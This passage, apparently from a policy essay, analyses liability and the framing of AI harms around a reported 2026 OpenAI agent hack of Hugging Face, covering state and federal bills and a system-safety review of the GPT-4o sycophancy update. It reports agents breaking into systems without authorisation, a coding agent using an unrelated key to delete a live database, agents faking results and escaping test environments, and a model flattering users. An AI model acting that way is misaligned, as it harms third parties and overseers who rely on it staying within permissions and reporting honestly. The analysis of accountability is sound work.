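Journalists used "rogue" more freely than OpenAI did in its August post, where it preferred "misaligned". The public radio station WNYC ran the headline *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) called the incident an "accidental hack".

Several writers objected to the description of the agents as "rogue". Ingram's *Should we be worried about the Hugging Face hack?* warned readers against imagining a *Terminator* film and pointed out that OpenAI had removed the models' guardrails for the test. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* accepted that the models took many steps without anyone's approval, but noted that people had chosen the goal, the tools, the computing power and the permissions.

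"Rogue" doesn't have to imply malice. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) uses it for an agent that pursues its assigned goal by methods beyond its authority. People who use such language don't necessarily want to excuse the company, either. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, argues for a kill switch and describes models that "went rogue". In Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, stressed that no human was in the loop and took this as a reason to worry more about what companies are building.

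Nguyen and colleagues complain that the same language now appears in official inquiries. They list investigations by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a coalition of state attorneys general and four individual states. So many investigations make it less likely that the word "rogue" persuades officials to leave the company alone. The coalition, for example, blames OpenAI for failing to test and deploy its technology responsibly, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The word could still influence what investigators ask, but nobody has measured whether it does.

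### Andrew Ferguson and the writing tool

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson sided with the critics at a Reuters event on 25 September. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that he described human-like language about agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability. If someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, he said, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He didn't want new laws yet because he thought regulators should first use existing ones. Within days, reports confirmed that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR.

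Two years earlier, Ferguson had seemed much less willing to hold an AI developer responsible. In 2024 the FTC took action against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, dissented. He argued that the law required proof of a substantial injury that consumers couldn't avoid, and that the FTC shouldn't penalise the maker of a multipurpose tool just because others could use it to deceive. By the end of 2025 the FTC, now led by Ferguson, had cancelled its order against Rytr.

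The two positions are consistent if responsibility belongs to whoever gives the tool its instructions. Rytr's customers decided whether to ask for fake reviews, whereas OpenAI built the agents, set their task and ran them itself. Hugging Face was also a victim, while Ferguson didn't think the FTC had proved in Rytr's case the kind of injury the law requires.

But Ferguson's comparison with a tool doesn't address the hardest part of the July incident, which is that the agents did something they had not been told to do. To hold OpenAI responsible for that, he needs a further principle, such as a duty to guard against behaviour that a company could have expected. That principle could also apply to a company like Rytr, since anyone who sells a machine for writing reviews can expect some customers to write fake ones with it. To keep both positions, he would have to explain why the duty covers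 a company's own use of its system but not its customers' use.

*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident in April involving a coding agent working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent ran into a problem with its credentials, found a key in an unrelated file and used it to delete storage that held the company's live database. Cursor had supplied the agent, and Anthropic the model inside it. If responsibility simply falls on whoever instructed the agent, it falls on PocketOS, which was the victim.

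### Hacking laws and human intent

In the week after Ferguson's remarks, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified at a Senate hearing titled "Rogue AI". Zweifel-Keegan reports that Ohm agreed that agents don't act independently of their creators, but argued that hacking laws are badly suited to making anyone liable for what agents do. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires a person to have accessed a computer "intentionally".

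The law firm Alston & Bird had already written that a human who knowingly broke into another organisation's systems in this way would be committing a crime, but that the position is more complex when an agent does it. In *AI Gone Rogue*, the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) had raised the same question about Anthropic, whose models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during similar tests.

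Under this kind of law, a prosecutor would probably have to show that somebody at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, and the word "misaligned" implies that nobody did. Describing the event as a series of management failures wouldn't help the prosecutor, because carelessness isn't intent. If agents have no intent of their own, as Nguyen and colleagues maintain, and no person intended the break-in, the law's intent requirement isn't met.

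Claims of negligence, unfair business practices or misleading statements don't usually require proof that anyone intended a hack. Showing that the behaviour was unintended therefore helps a company much less against these claims, and the record of who knew what on 27 June and 7 July matters more.

### California's suit

California brought claims of that kind when it sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of unfair business practices, misleading the public about safety, and creating a public nuisance, which here means endangering the public. He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

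Bonta called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth and speed ahead of safety (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and "self-serving blog posts" (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026).

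OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". He described OpenAI's efforts to address "misaligned model activity", including published reports and stronger safeguards. His statement, at least as reporters quoted it, fits the critics' idea of an excuse better than the August documents do, because it mentions the models' behaviour and the industry's difficulties but not the decisions to keep testing.

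The claim about other labs has some support. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. If the problem is industry-wide, an order against one company will leave most of it in place, which is a fair argument for rules that bind every developer. But the argument is risky for OpenAI to make in court, because the more widely developers knew that agents behave this way, the harder it is for any of them to say that an attack was unforeseeable. Being no worse than competitors can be evidence of reasonable care, but courts sometimes find that a whole industry has been careless.

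How predictable the attack was depends on how precisely one describes it. OpenAI says that AI systems have been finding ways to cheat for at least a decade, so it could certainly have expected cheating on a test. In May it probably had less reason to expect hundreds of agents to cooperate in hacking another company. By 7 July, its staff knew that agents had reached the internet without permission and taken control of an internal system, which made an attack on an outsider much easier to predict.

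California also limits developers' ability to blame an autonomous AI in their defense, so OpenAI will probably have to defend its own conduct. The suit was less than three weeks old in early December, and its claims remain allegations. The court has yet to decide whether testing a dangerous model can be a public nuisance, what safeguards a careful company would have used, and whether OpenAI's promises about safety misled anyone. If the case goes far enough, the state may obtain the internal messages that the independent investigators had no mandate to examine.

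## Developer liability in California's SB 1047 and later bills

California is suing OpenAI under general laws on business practices and public nuisance because it has no statute that specifically makes AI developers liable for catastrophic harm. Its legislature passed a bill to create one, Senate Bill 1047, in August 2024. The encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. Opponents had argued that the law should punish people who misuse AI instead of the companies that build it, so the fate of this bill and its successors is evidence of how much that argument can influence legislation.

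### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered only very large models. Until 2027, that meant a model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Anyone who spent over $10 million and used a large amount of computing power to retrain such a model also counted as a developer. If someone modified a model more cheaply, the original developer still had to take reasonable care over the modified copy.

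The bill concerned "critical harm" that a model "caused or materially enabled", of four kinds:

| Kind of critical harm | Size | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| Someone makes or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Mass casualties | Misuse |
| The model attacks critical infrastructure, or gives precise instructions for an attack | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | Misuse or misalignment |
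| The model acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime for a human | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | Often misalignment |
| Other grave harm to public safety | Comparable to the above | Any |

The developer had the same duties in every row. They applied even if a terrorist had built the weapon, because "materially enabled" covered that case. The third row also avoids a problem with hacking laws, which require a person to have intended the break-in. A court would have asked whether the model's conduct would be a crime if a human did it, but it would still have had to imagine what that human was thinking.

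SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer would not have been liable for a chatbot that repeated a textbook. It also excluded harm from a model combined with other software if the model had not materially added to what that software could do.

SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft and misuse, prepare a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol with senior staff responsible for carrying it out. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. It could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. From 2026, it would also have needed a yearly independent audit. Describing a harm as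 "misalignment" tends to leave out the company's decisions about testing, release and monitoring, all of which the bill would have regulated.

Developers also had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about safety incidents. These included a model acting without a user's request in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. That definition might have covered the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

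SB 1047's duty of reasonable care would not have required developers to prevent every harm. Suppose a model refused nearly every request for help with a weapon, but a skilled team tricked it after months of trying. The developer might well have met the standard if its safeguards were as good as its competitors' and it had followed its own protocol. It would have been much more likely to be held liable if it had skipped tests promised in that protocol. The bill required courts to consider how a developer's protocol compared with its competitors', which could have helped a careless company whose competitors were also careless, but this was only one factor.

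Only the attorney general could sue under the bill for these failures. A violation that caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety could bring a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, those limits are $20 million and $60 million. The attorney general could also seek damages. A contract clause passing this liability to customers would have been void, including one like the clause in Meta's Llama licences that makes users cover claims against Meta.

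### Amendments before the vote

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024 with a stricter test. Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes a "positive safety determination", which required the developer to reasonably believe that its model did not have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. Developers also had to install reasonable safeguards to stop users from exploiting such capabilities.

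LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists several amended versions of the bill, the last two from 19 and 22 August. In those final weeks Wiener accepted several changes that Anthropic had requested. He replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the duty of reasonable care, dropped a planned regulatory agency, and removed the threat of perjury charges for false statements to the state. He also limited the main civil penalties to violations that had already caused harm to people, property damage, theft or an imminent threat. Anthropic had argued that the state should deter disasters by making companies liable for them, and should be slower to punish poor precautions that had not yet led to harm.

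The change in penalties would have mattered if a company had dropped its tests to meet a launch date and no harm had resulted. The attorney general could have asked a court to order the company to comply, but probably could not have obtained a penalty. The company would have paid much less than an equally careless one whose model did cause harm.

The bill held developers responsible for other people's misuse from its first version, and the amendments did not change that. Opponents who wanted to hold only the misuser responsible therefore did not persuade the legislature.

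### Arguments over who should answer for misuse

The start-up investor Y Combinator made the misuse argument most directly. In a June 2024 letter, it and the founders of many AI companies wrote that responsibility should rest with people who abuse a tool, because its developers often can't predict every use. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li made a similar objection that August. Andrew Ng, who compares AI to a laptop, wanted the state to regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself.

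Some of this criticism applied to a harsher bill than the one the legislature passed. A developer that took reasonable care would not have violated the bill, however badly a customer behaved, and few start-ups spend $100 million training a model. Regulating applications also works better for some dangers than for others. A regulator can inspect a medical chatbot before hospitals buy it, but someone using AI to make a biological weapon would not apply for approval.

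Companies that publish their models' weights had a stronger case against the bill, because they might have had to defend their safeguards in court years after they could no longer change them. Meta warned that the bill would discourage open release. This objection is partly the misuse argument again, since developers worried that they would be held responsible for strangers' modifications.

Other opponents made different arguments. OpenAI wrote that the bill could slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that Congress should handle national security risks. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, complained that it focused on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected existing harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. After the veto, CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" and endangered California's position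 as a global centre for it.

Supporters replied that only developers can prevent some harms in time. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies wrote that it was feasible and appropriate for those companies to test their strongest models for severe dangers and build reasonable safeguards. The supporters' argument is most convincing for weapons of mass destruction, because the developer can examine the model before anyone else has access. Punishing a terrorist afterward can't undo a massacre, and a terrorist who expects to die in the attack has little reason to fear punishment.

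The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which had all sponsored SB 1047, responded to its veto in a joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). The Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which produced *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, so an organisation that sorts risks by source was also campaigning to make developers liable.

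The press described SB 1047 in different ways. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* presented it as an attempt to stop "bad actors" from using AI to cause critical harm. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) emphasised developers' safety plans and their liability for models they directly control. The bill placed duties on developers and companies that rent out computing power, and none on users, which might not have been clear from Engadget's description alone.

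### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted regulation to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

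Newsom did not include misuse by customers among these reasons. He came closest when he wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable", but he wrote this alongside calls for safety protocols and proactive guardrails, and may have meant companies as well as criminals. He also agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

Newsom's first objection had some merit, because a company that found a cheaper way to train could build a dangerous model for less than the bill's $100 million minimum. But if anything, that would justify regulating more developers. The bill let the state revise the computing power threshold from 2027, but not remove the minimum cost. Newsom's objection that the bill ignored the setting in which a model is used is closer to Ng's view that lawmakers should regulate applications. It is weaker for weapons,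 since instructions for making a pathogen are dangerous in any setting.

Newsom may have had reasons for the veto beyond those he stated. He began his objections by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and prominent Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, had publicly opposed the bill. This suggests that he gave weight to the industry's interests but doesn't show how much. Wiener called the veto a setback for "oversight of massive corporations that are making critical decisions", according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*.

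### Disclosure instead of liability

Most of the laws and bills that followed treat both misuse and misalignment as the developer's concern, but few make the developer pay the victims:

| Measure | Effect on developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Must publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |
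| California AB 316 | Can't plead that the AI caused the harm autonomously | In force since January 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to SB 53, with yearly independent audits | Signed in July 2026, takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Would gain protection from liability for catastrophes | No reported progress since May 2026 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Would face audits, outside verification and emergency orders | In House committees since July 2026 |
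| Federal Senate draft | Would owe a duty of care, and the government could block releases | Under negotiation in September 2026, not reported to have passed |

Wiener tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models above the same computing threshold as SB 1047. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with weapons and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

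SB 53 imposes no general duty of reasonable care and does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $20 million for a first violation by the developer of the $200 million model. Developers are penalized for breaking their published promises, so one that promises little risks fewer penalties. The law may still help victims indirectly, because a company that has published a warning about a danger or reported an earlier incident will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

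New York made a similar change within one bill. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after negotiating amendments that removed this ban and brought the act close to SB 53.

The Daily Herald reports that Illinois modelled SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on the California and New York laws. The Illinois act covers the risk that a model could help a user create a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. It also requires yearly independent audits, which SB 53 does not, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* notes that the act gives victims no new right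 to sue. Zimmermann's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the bill before the legislature passed it.

### The end of one excuse in California

California's AB 316 deals with the charge against "misalignment" more directly than any of the longer laws. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or present evidence that someone else was also at fault.

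In the invented arson case, the company could not defend itself by saying that its chatbot had decided on its own to help. It could still argue that the man who lit the fire deserved most of the blame, and a jury could assign him 70% of the fault. So California has ruled out the simplest version of the misalignment excuse by statute, but courts still decide how much weight to give the misuse excuse.

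Courts might have rejected the autonomy defence even without AB 316, since a manufacturer can't usually avoid responsibility for a product by blaming the product itself. The bill is probably most useful for agents, where the law is less settled. After the attack on Hugging Face, Stan (2026) wrote in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that nobody was quite sure who was. In California, at least, a company can't avoid liability by saying the agent acted alone. But someone who sues still has to prove the rest of the case, which usually includes showing that the company was careless or its product was defective.

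### Illinois and the liability shield

By contrast, a bill that State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in Illinois in February 2026 would have limited developers' liability. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, a developer would not be liable for a critical harm unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify for this protection, it would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on the model's risks. It could also qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements or agreeing to federal evaluations, provided it had a similar protocol.

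The bill defines critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI that, without meaningful human intervention, does something that would be a crime if a person did it. The liability shield therefore covers both misuse and misalignment. US law protects gun makers when someone else commits a crime with their product, but an AI developer could use this shield even if no human had misused the AI.

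Because of these thresholds, the bill would let developers claim immunity in the disasters that most need preventing, but not in smaller ones. Suppose a developer negligently releases a model that helps a terrorist poison a water supply. If 99 people are seriously injured and there is little property damage, the victims can sue for negligence, but with 100 serious injuries the developer can claim immunity.

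The shield would also give companies a reason to promise less. A company that promised to test week-long conversations, then dropped the tests to launch early, would lose the shield for not following its protocol. A company that never promised those tests could skip them and keep the shield, unless a court found that skipping them was reckless. Supporters could reply that some published precautions are better than none, and that a single catastrophe could otherwise bankrupt a developer for an honest mistake. But victims would then bear the cost of that mistake, and the bill creates no fund to compensate them.

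PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes OpenAI's support for the bill as a notable shift from resisting restrictive bills to promoting an unusually permissive one. The Illinois General Assembly's record, *SB3444* (2026), shows that the bill missed its committee deadline and that the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May. The record shows no later progress.

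Another Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), would expose developers to more lawsuits by letting victims sue over defective design and inadequate warnings. It would also make a deployer liable as a developer if the deployer caused the harm by deliberately misusing the product against its express warranty. The bill was in a Senate committee in February and is not reported to have passed. Of these proposals, Illinois lawmakers passed only the disclosure law that both companies had endorsed, so they neither greatly expanded developers' liability nor removed it.

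### Congress and the power of the states

President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI. Six months later, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that some states, including Illinois, were increasingly regulating it. Congress has since considered pre-emption, which would replace state AI laws with federal ones.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years but left states free to regulate how people use and deploy AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this could override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The lawyer Charlie Bullock, who argued for fixing the draft in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), thought it contained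 the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but that its pre-emption of state laws was so broad that it would do more harm than good.

A legal line between development and use can affect who is held responsible for harm. If Congress stopped states from regulating developers and replaced their laws with only weak duties, states could still regulate deployers and users, who often have less power to make a model safe. Pre-emption would then shift responsibility away from developers, as critics of the term "misuse" describe, even if nobody used the word.

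Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause in July when they introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the act would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. States would keep laws that apply generally, laws protecting children, and rules for deployers and users. Ordinary product liability suits would therefore probably survive, and so would AB 316, which concerns what defendants can argue in court.

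The act would also impose federal duties on developers. Those that broke the main rules could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and the largest would have to give licensed outside experts continuing access to their records. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if a company was using it only internally, so the act would cover dangers that laws on public releases would miss.

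LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the act went to two House committees on 23 July. A separate Senate draft came closer to SB 1047. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published any text by mid-September. Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

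Other federal bills deal with liability more directly. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue developers over defective AI systems. A few months earlier, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the RISE Act, which would protect developers from some suits when professionals such as doctors use the developers' tools. Neither bill is reported to have become law.

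The DEFIANCE Act, a narrower bill aimed at users, made more progress, passing the Senate in January 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker*. It would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue individuals who knowingly make, share or request them. Unlike the EU's ban on systems that make such images, it would not require developers to add safeguards.

### How much the misuse argument mattered

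The argument that only misusers should be responsible had little visible effect on the duties lawmakers wrote for developers. The California legislature kept duties over misuse in SB 1047 through every round of amendments, and Newsom did not cite misuse when he vetoed the bill. The three state disclosure laws all cover AI help with weapons. Arguments about cost, open source and competition had a more visible effect. Wiener's amendments protected people who make cheap modifications to open models, and Newsom worried about curtailing innovation.

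Lawmakers have repeatedly accepted that developers should help prevent misuse, but they have been much less willing to make developers pay when prevention fails. The misuse argument may have persuaded them only on liability. They may also have feared driving companies away, or companies may have accepted disclosure because it was cheap. The public record doesn't show how much each of these mattered, and lobbyists may have made different arguments in private from those in the published letters.

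OpenAI's positions make the second and third explanations more plausible in its case. It opposed SB 1047, endorsed the Illinois disclosure law and backed the Illinois shield. OpenAI said in 2024 that it preferred a national law, which could explain its opposition to SB 1047 but not its later support for a state law that reduced liability.

These bills are a weaker test of the charge against "structural risk", because their definitions of catastrophe leave out monopoly, job losses and surveillance. But they do bind all large developers at once, as writers on structural risk recommend for a race between developers. SB 1047 also included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give academic researchers and start-ups access to resources now concentrated in large companies. SB 53 kept the idea, but the legislature made the cluster depend on later funding, which its supporters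 still had to win in the state budget.

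## Proposed framings that name who is responsible

Critics of the usual labels have proposed several replacements, including Nguyen and colleagues' "AI model hazards". The most developed is system safety, an engineering approach that treats accidents as failures of control across a whole organisation, not of one part. Other proposals start from who is best placed to manage a risk, from records of past incidents, or from whose actions led to the harm and whether they intended it. To be worth adopting, a replacement should show the company decisions that "misuse", "misalignment" and "structural risk" leave out, while keeping what those labels do well.

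### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed much of the modern approach. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, she writes that the most effective explanations of accidents "go beyond assigning blame" and help engineers learn about all the causes, including social and organisational ones.

A system can fail even though every part works as designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected the ground. Engineers knew that the sensors also gave false signals whenever the legs unfolded, but nobody had put this in the software's requirements, so the software shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still 40 metres up.

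The handbook teaches Leveson's method for finding such problems in advance, System-Theoretic Process Analysis. An analyst works through five things:

1. Losses: what the people with a stake in the system refuse to lose, such as lives, property or private data.
2. Hazards: states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. At a nuclear plant, a release of radioactive material is a hazard. The wind that blows it towards a city isn't, because the plant's engineers can't control the wind.
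3. Control structure: who or what controls each part of the system, and what feedback each controller receives.
4. Unsafe control actions: a controller does something dangerous, fails to do something necessary, acts at the wrong time, or stops too early or too late.
5. Causes: why a controller might do this, for example because of missing feedback, a false belief about the system or a badly written requirement.

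In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) identifies the unsafe action in the lander's case as the command to disable the thrusters while the spacecraft was in the air. A false signal caused the command by giving the software wrong information about where the spacecraft was.

Leveson and Thomas apply the term "control" to valves and checklists, but also to management, regulation, insurance and the courts. An analyst who follows the method therefore has to look at executives and regulators as well as the machine, whereas an engineer looking for misalignment can stop at the training data.

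### Applying system safety to AI

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI. He argues that model design alone cannot make an AI system safe, because safety also depends on the people and institutions around it. He says the controller of any process needs a goal that includes safety limits, the power to act, a way to observe what is happening, and an adequate model of the process.

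Dobbe's main example of failure is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. An automated system helped pick out the families, partly by ethnicity and income. Officials could act on its results, but it worked from illegitimate inputs, took no account of what an accusation did to a family, and had no safeguards against mistakes. Dobbe's analysis also covers the government's failure to give families a proper way to challenge the accusation, which the label "biased algorithm" would leave out.

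Raji and Dobbe make a similar point about the Tempe crash and an earlier Tesla crash. They argue that the companies were in effect testing unfinished products in public, so everyone should have expected the technology to fail, and the important question was what would protect people when it did. They also describe a cancer hospital in Texas that spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson. Privacy laws kept the system from learning from patients' records, so it relied on guidelines and published studies, and no doctor trusted it enough to use it on patients. Better training might have helped, but Raji and Dobbe suggest that some tasks are unsuitable for machine learning, in which case we should question the decision to use it at all.

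System safety has some official recognition, since an earlier edition of the International AI Safety Report mentioned it. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) found this encouraging but thought the field still understood safety in mostly technical terms.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April. (Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI, had died two weeks before the update.) Blogger Simon Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, is fuller and has enough detail to try out Leveson's method.

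The loss to prevent is harm to people who act on the chatbot's encouragement. The hazard is that ChatGPT endorses dangerous or false beliefs while millions of people are using it. OpenAI can't control whether a particular user is in distress, just as the nuclear engineers can't control the wind, but it can control which model that user talks to. It therefore has to avoid releasing a model that endorses such beliefs, and to detect and withdraw one quickly if it is released.

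According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Leveson's companion method for past accidents is a way to work out what each part of the system was responsible for, what it did wrong and why. The table gives the same information for the people in OpenAI's account.

| Who | What they controlled | What feedback they had | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who trained the model | The signals that rewarded its answers | Each change looked beneficial by itself | Together, the changes weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check |
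| Staff who chose the launch tests | Which problems could block a release | Earlier discussions of sycophancy in GPT-4o | No launch test measured it |
| Expert testers | Advice to those who approved the release | Their own conversations with the model | Some said it felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy |
| Those who approved the release | Whether the public got the update | Good test scores, a trial that users liked, and the testers' doubts | They released it |
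| Staff who watched the launch | Emergency changes and withdrawal | Early usage and complaints | They needed two days to recognise the problem |

One of the new reward signals came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial before launch also measured whether users liked the model. So the company trained and checked the model on much the same kind of evidence, and a model that pleased people too much did well in both.

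The clearest unsafe action was the release, which OpenAI calls "the wrong call". The people who approved it had the power to stop it and a warning that something was wrong. The testers had the warning but apparently couldn't block the launch. The staff who trained the model could change its behaviour but had seen mostly good results. The approvers mistakenly treated users' enjoyment of the model as evidence that it was good for those users.

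An earlier decision made that mistake more likely. OpenAI writes that the safety tests able to block a launch mostly concerned "direct harms performed by a malicious user". It also tested answers about suicide and health, but it used its measures of deception and false statements more to track progress than to block a launch. So a model that helped criminals was more likely to fail the launch tests than one that misled ordinary users. OpenAI doesn't say that this came from sorting risks into misuse and misalignment, but it is an example of a developer guarding its launches better against one source of harm than another.

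After the withdrawal, the company promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if the evidence was only testers' impressions. In Leveson's terms, it gave an existing source of feedback more control over the release.

OpenAI gave this account without using system safety, so a company that wants to disclose its decisions doesn't need a special vocabulary. The method is more useful for showing what the company left out. OpenAI didn't name the people who approved the release, explain whether they were working to a deadline, or say why there was no launch test for a risk that staff had already discussed. A full analysis would also cover the company's directors and the regulators, whom OpenAI didn't mention.

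### Asking who should manage a risk

In *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* (2026), a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Mulligan, Marda and Wang start from the harm and ask who should manage it, how, and at what point in the system. They object that current rules leave most of this work to AI companies, which concentrate on testing and adjusting models because that suits their staff and routines. A company can make progress on its own measures without much reducing the harm people suffer.

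They compare this to the flooding of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. The government later spent $14.5 billion on flood defences, but this addressed only one cause of the deaths, which had also resulted from run-down public services and other crumbling infrastructure.

To decide who should do what, they borrow four criteria from research on regulation: independence, expertise, practical capacity, and whether an organisation represents the people affected. Their worked example is sexual images made or shared without consent:

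- Companies that compile training data can remove such images before any model learns from them, which protects every model trained on that data.
- Organisations that work with victims, such as StopNCII, can help to identify the images and define what counts as abuse.
- Model developers can test and filter what their models produce.
- Payment companies can refuse to serve sites that profit from the images, and online platforms can remove them when victims complain.

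This framing is much more specific than "misuse", and it still makes the developer responsible for part of the work. Mulligan and colleagues also want developers to plan for foreseeable misuse, as product law requires of manufacturers, even when their terms of service forbid it.

But their framework covers the duty to prevent harm and offers little guidance on who should compensate a victim. A developer could even use it to spread its own responsibilities by pointing to everyone else on the list. It also works best when a harm involves many parties. Payment companies and victims' groups can do a lot about fake nude pictures but very little about a model that explains how to make a pathogen.

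### Six mechanisms of harm

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on reports of more than 200 real incidents. It identifies six ways in which AI leads to harm:

| Mechanism | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
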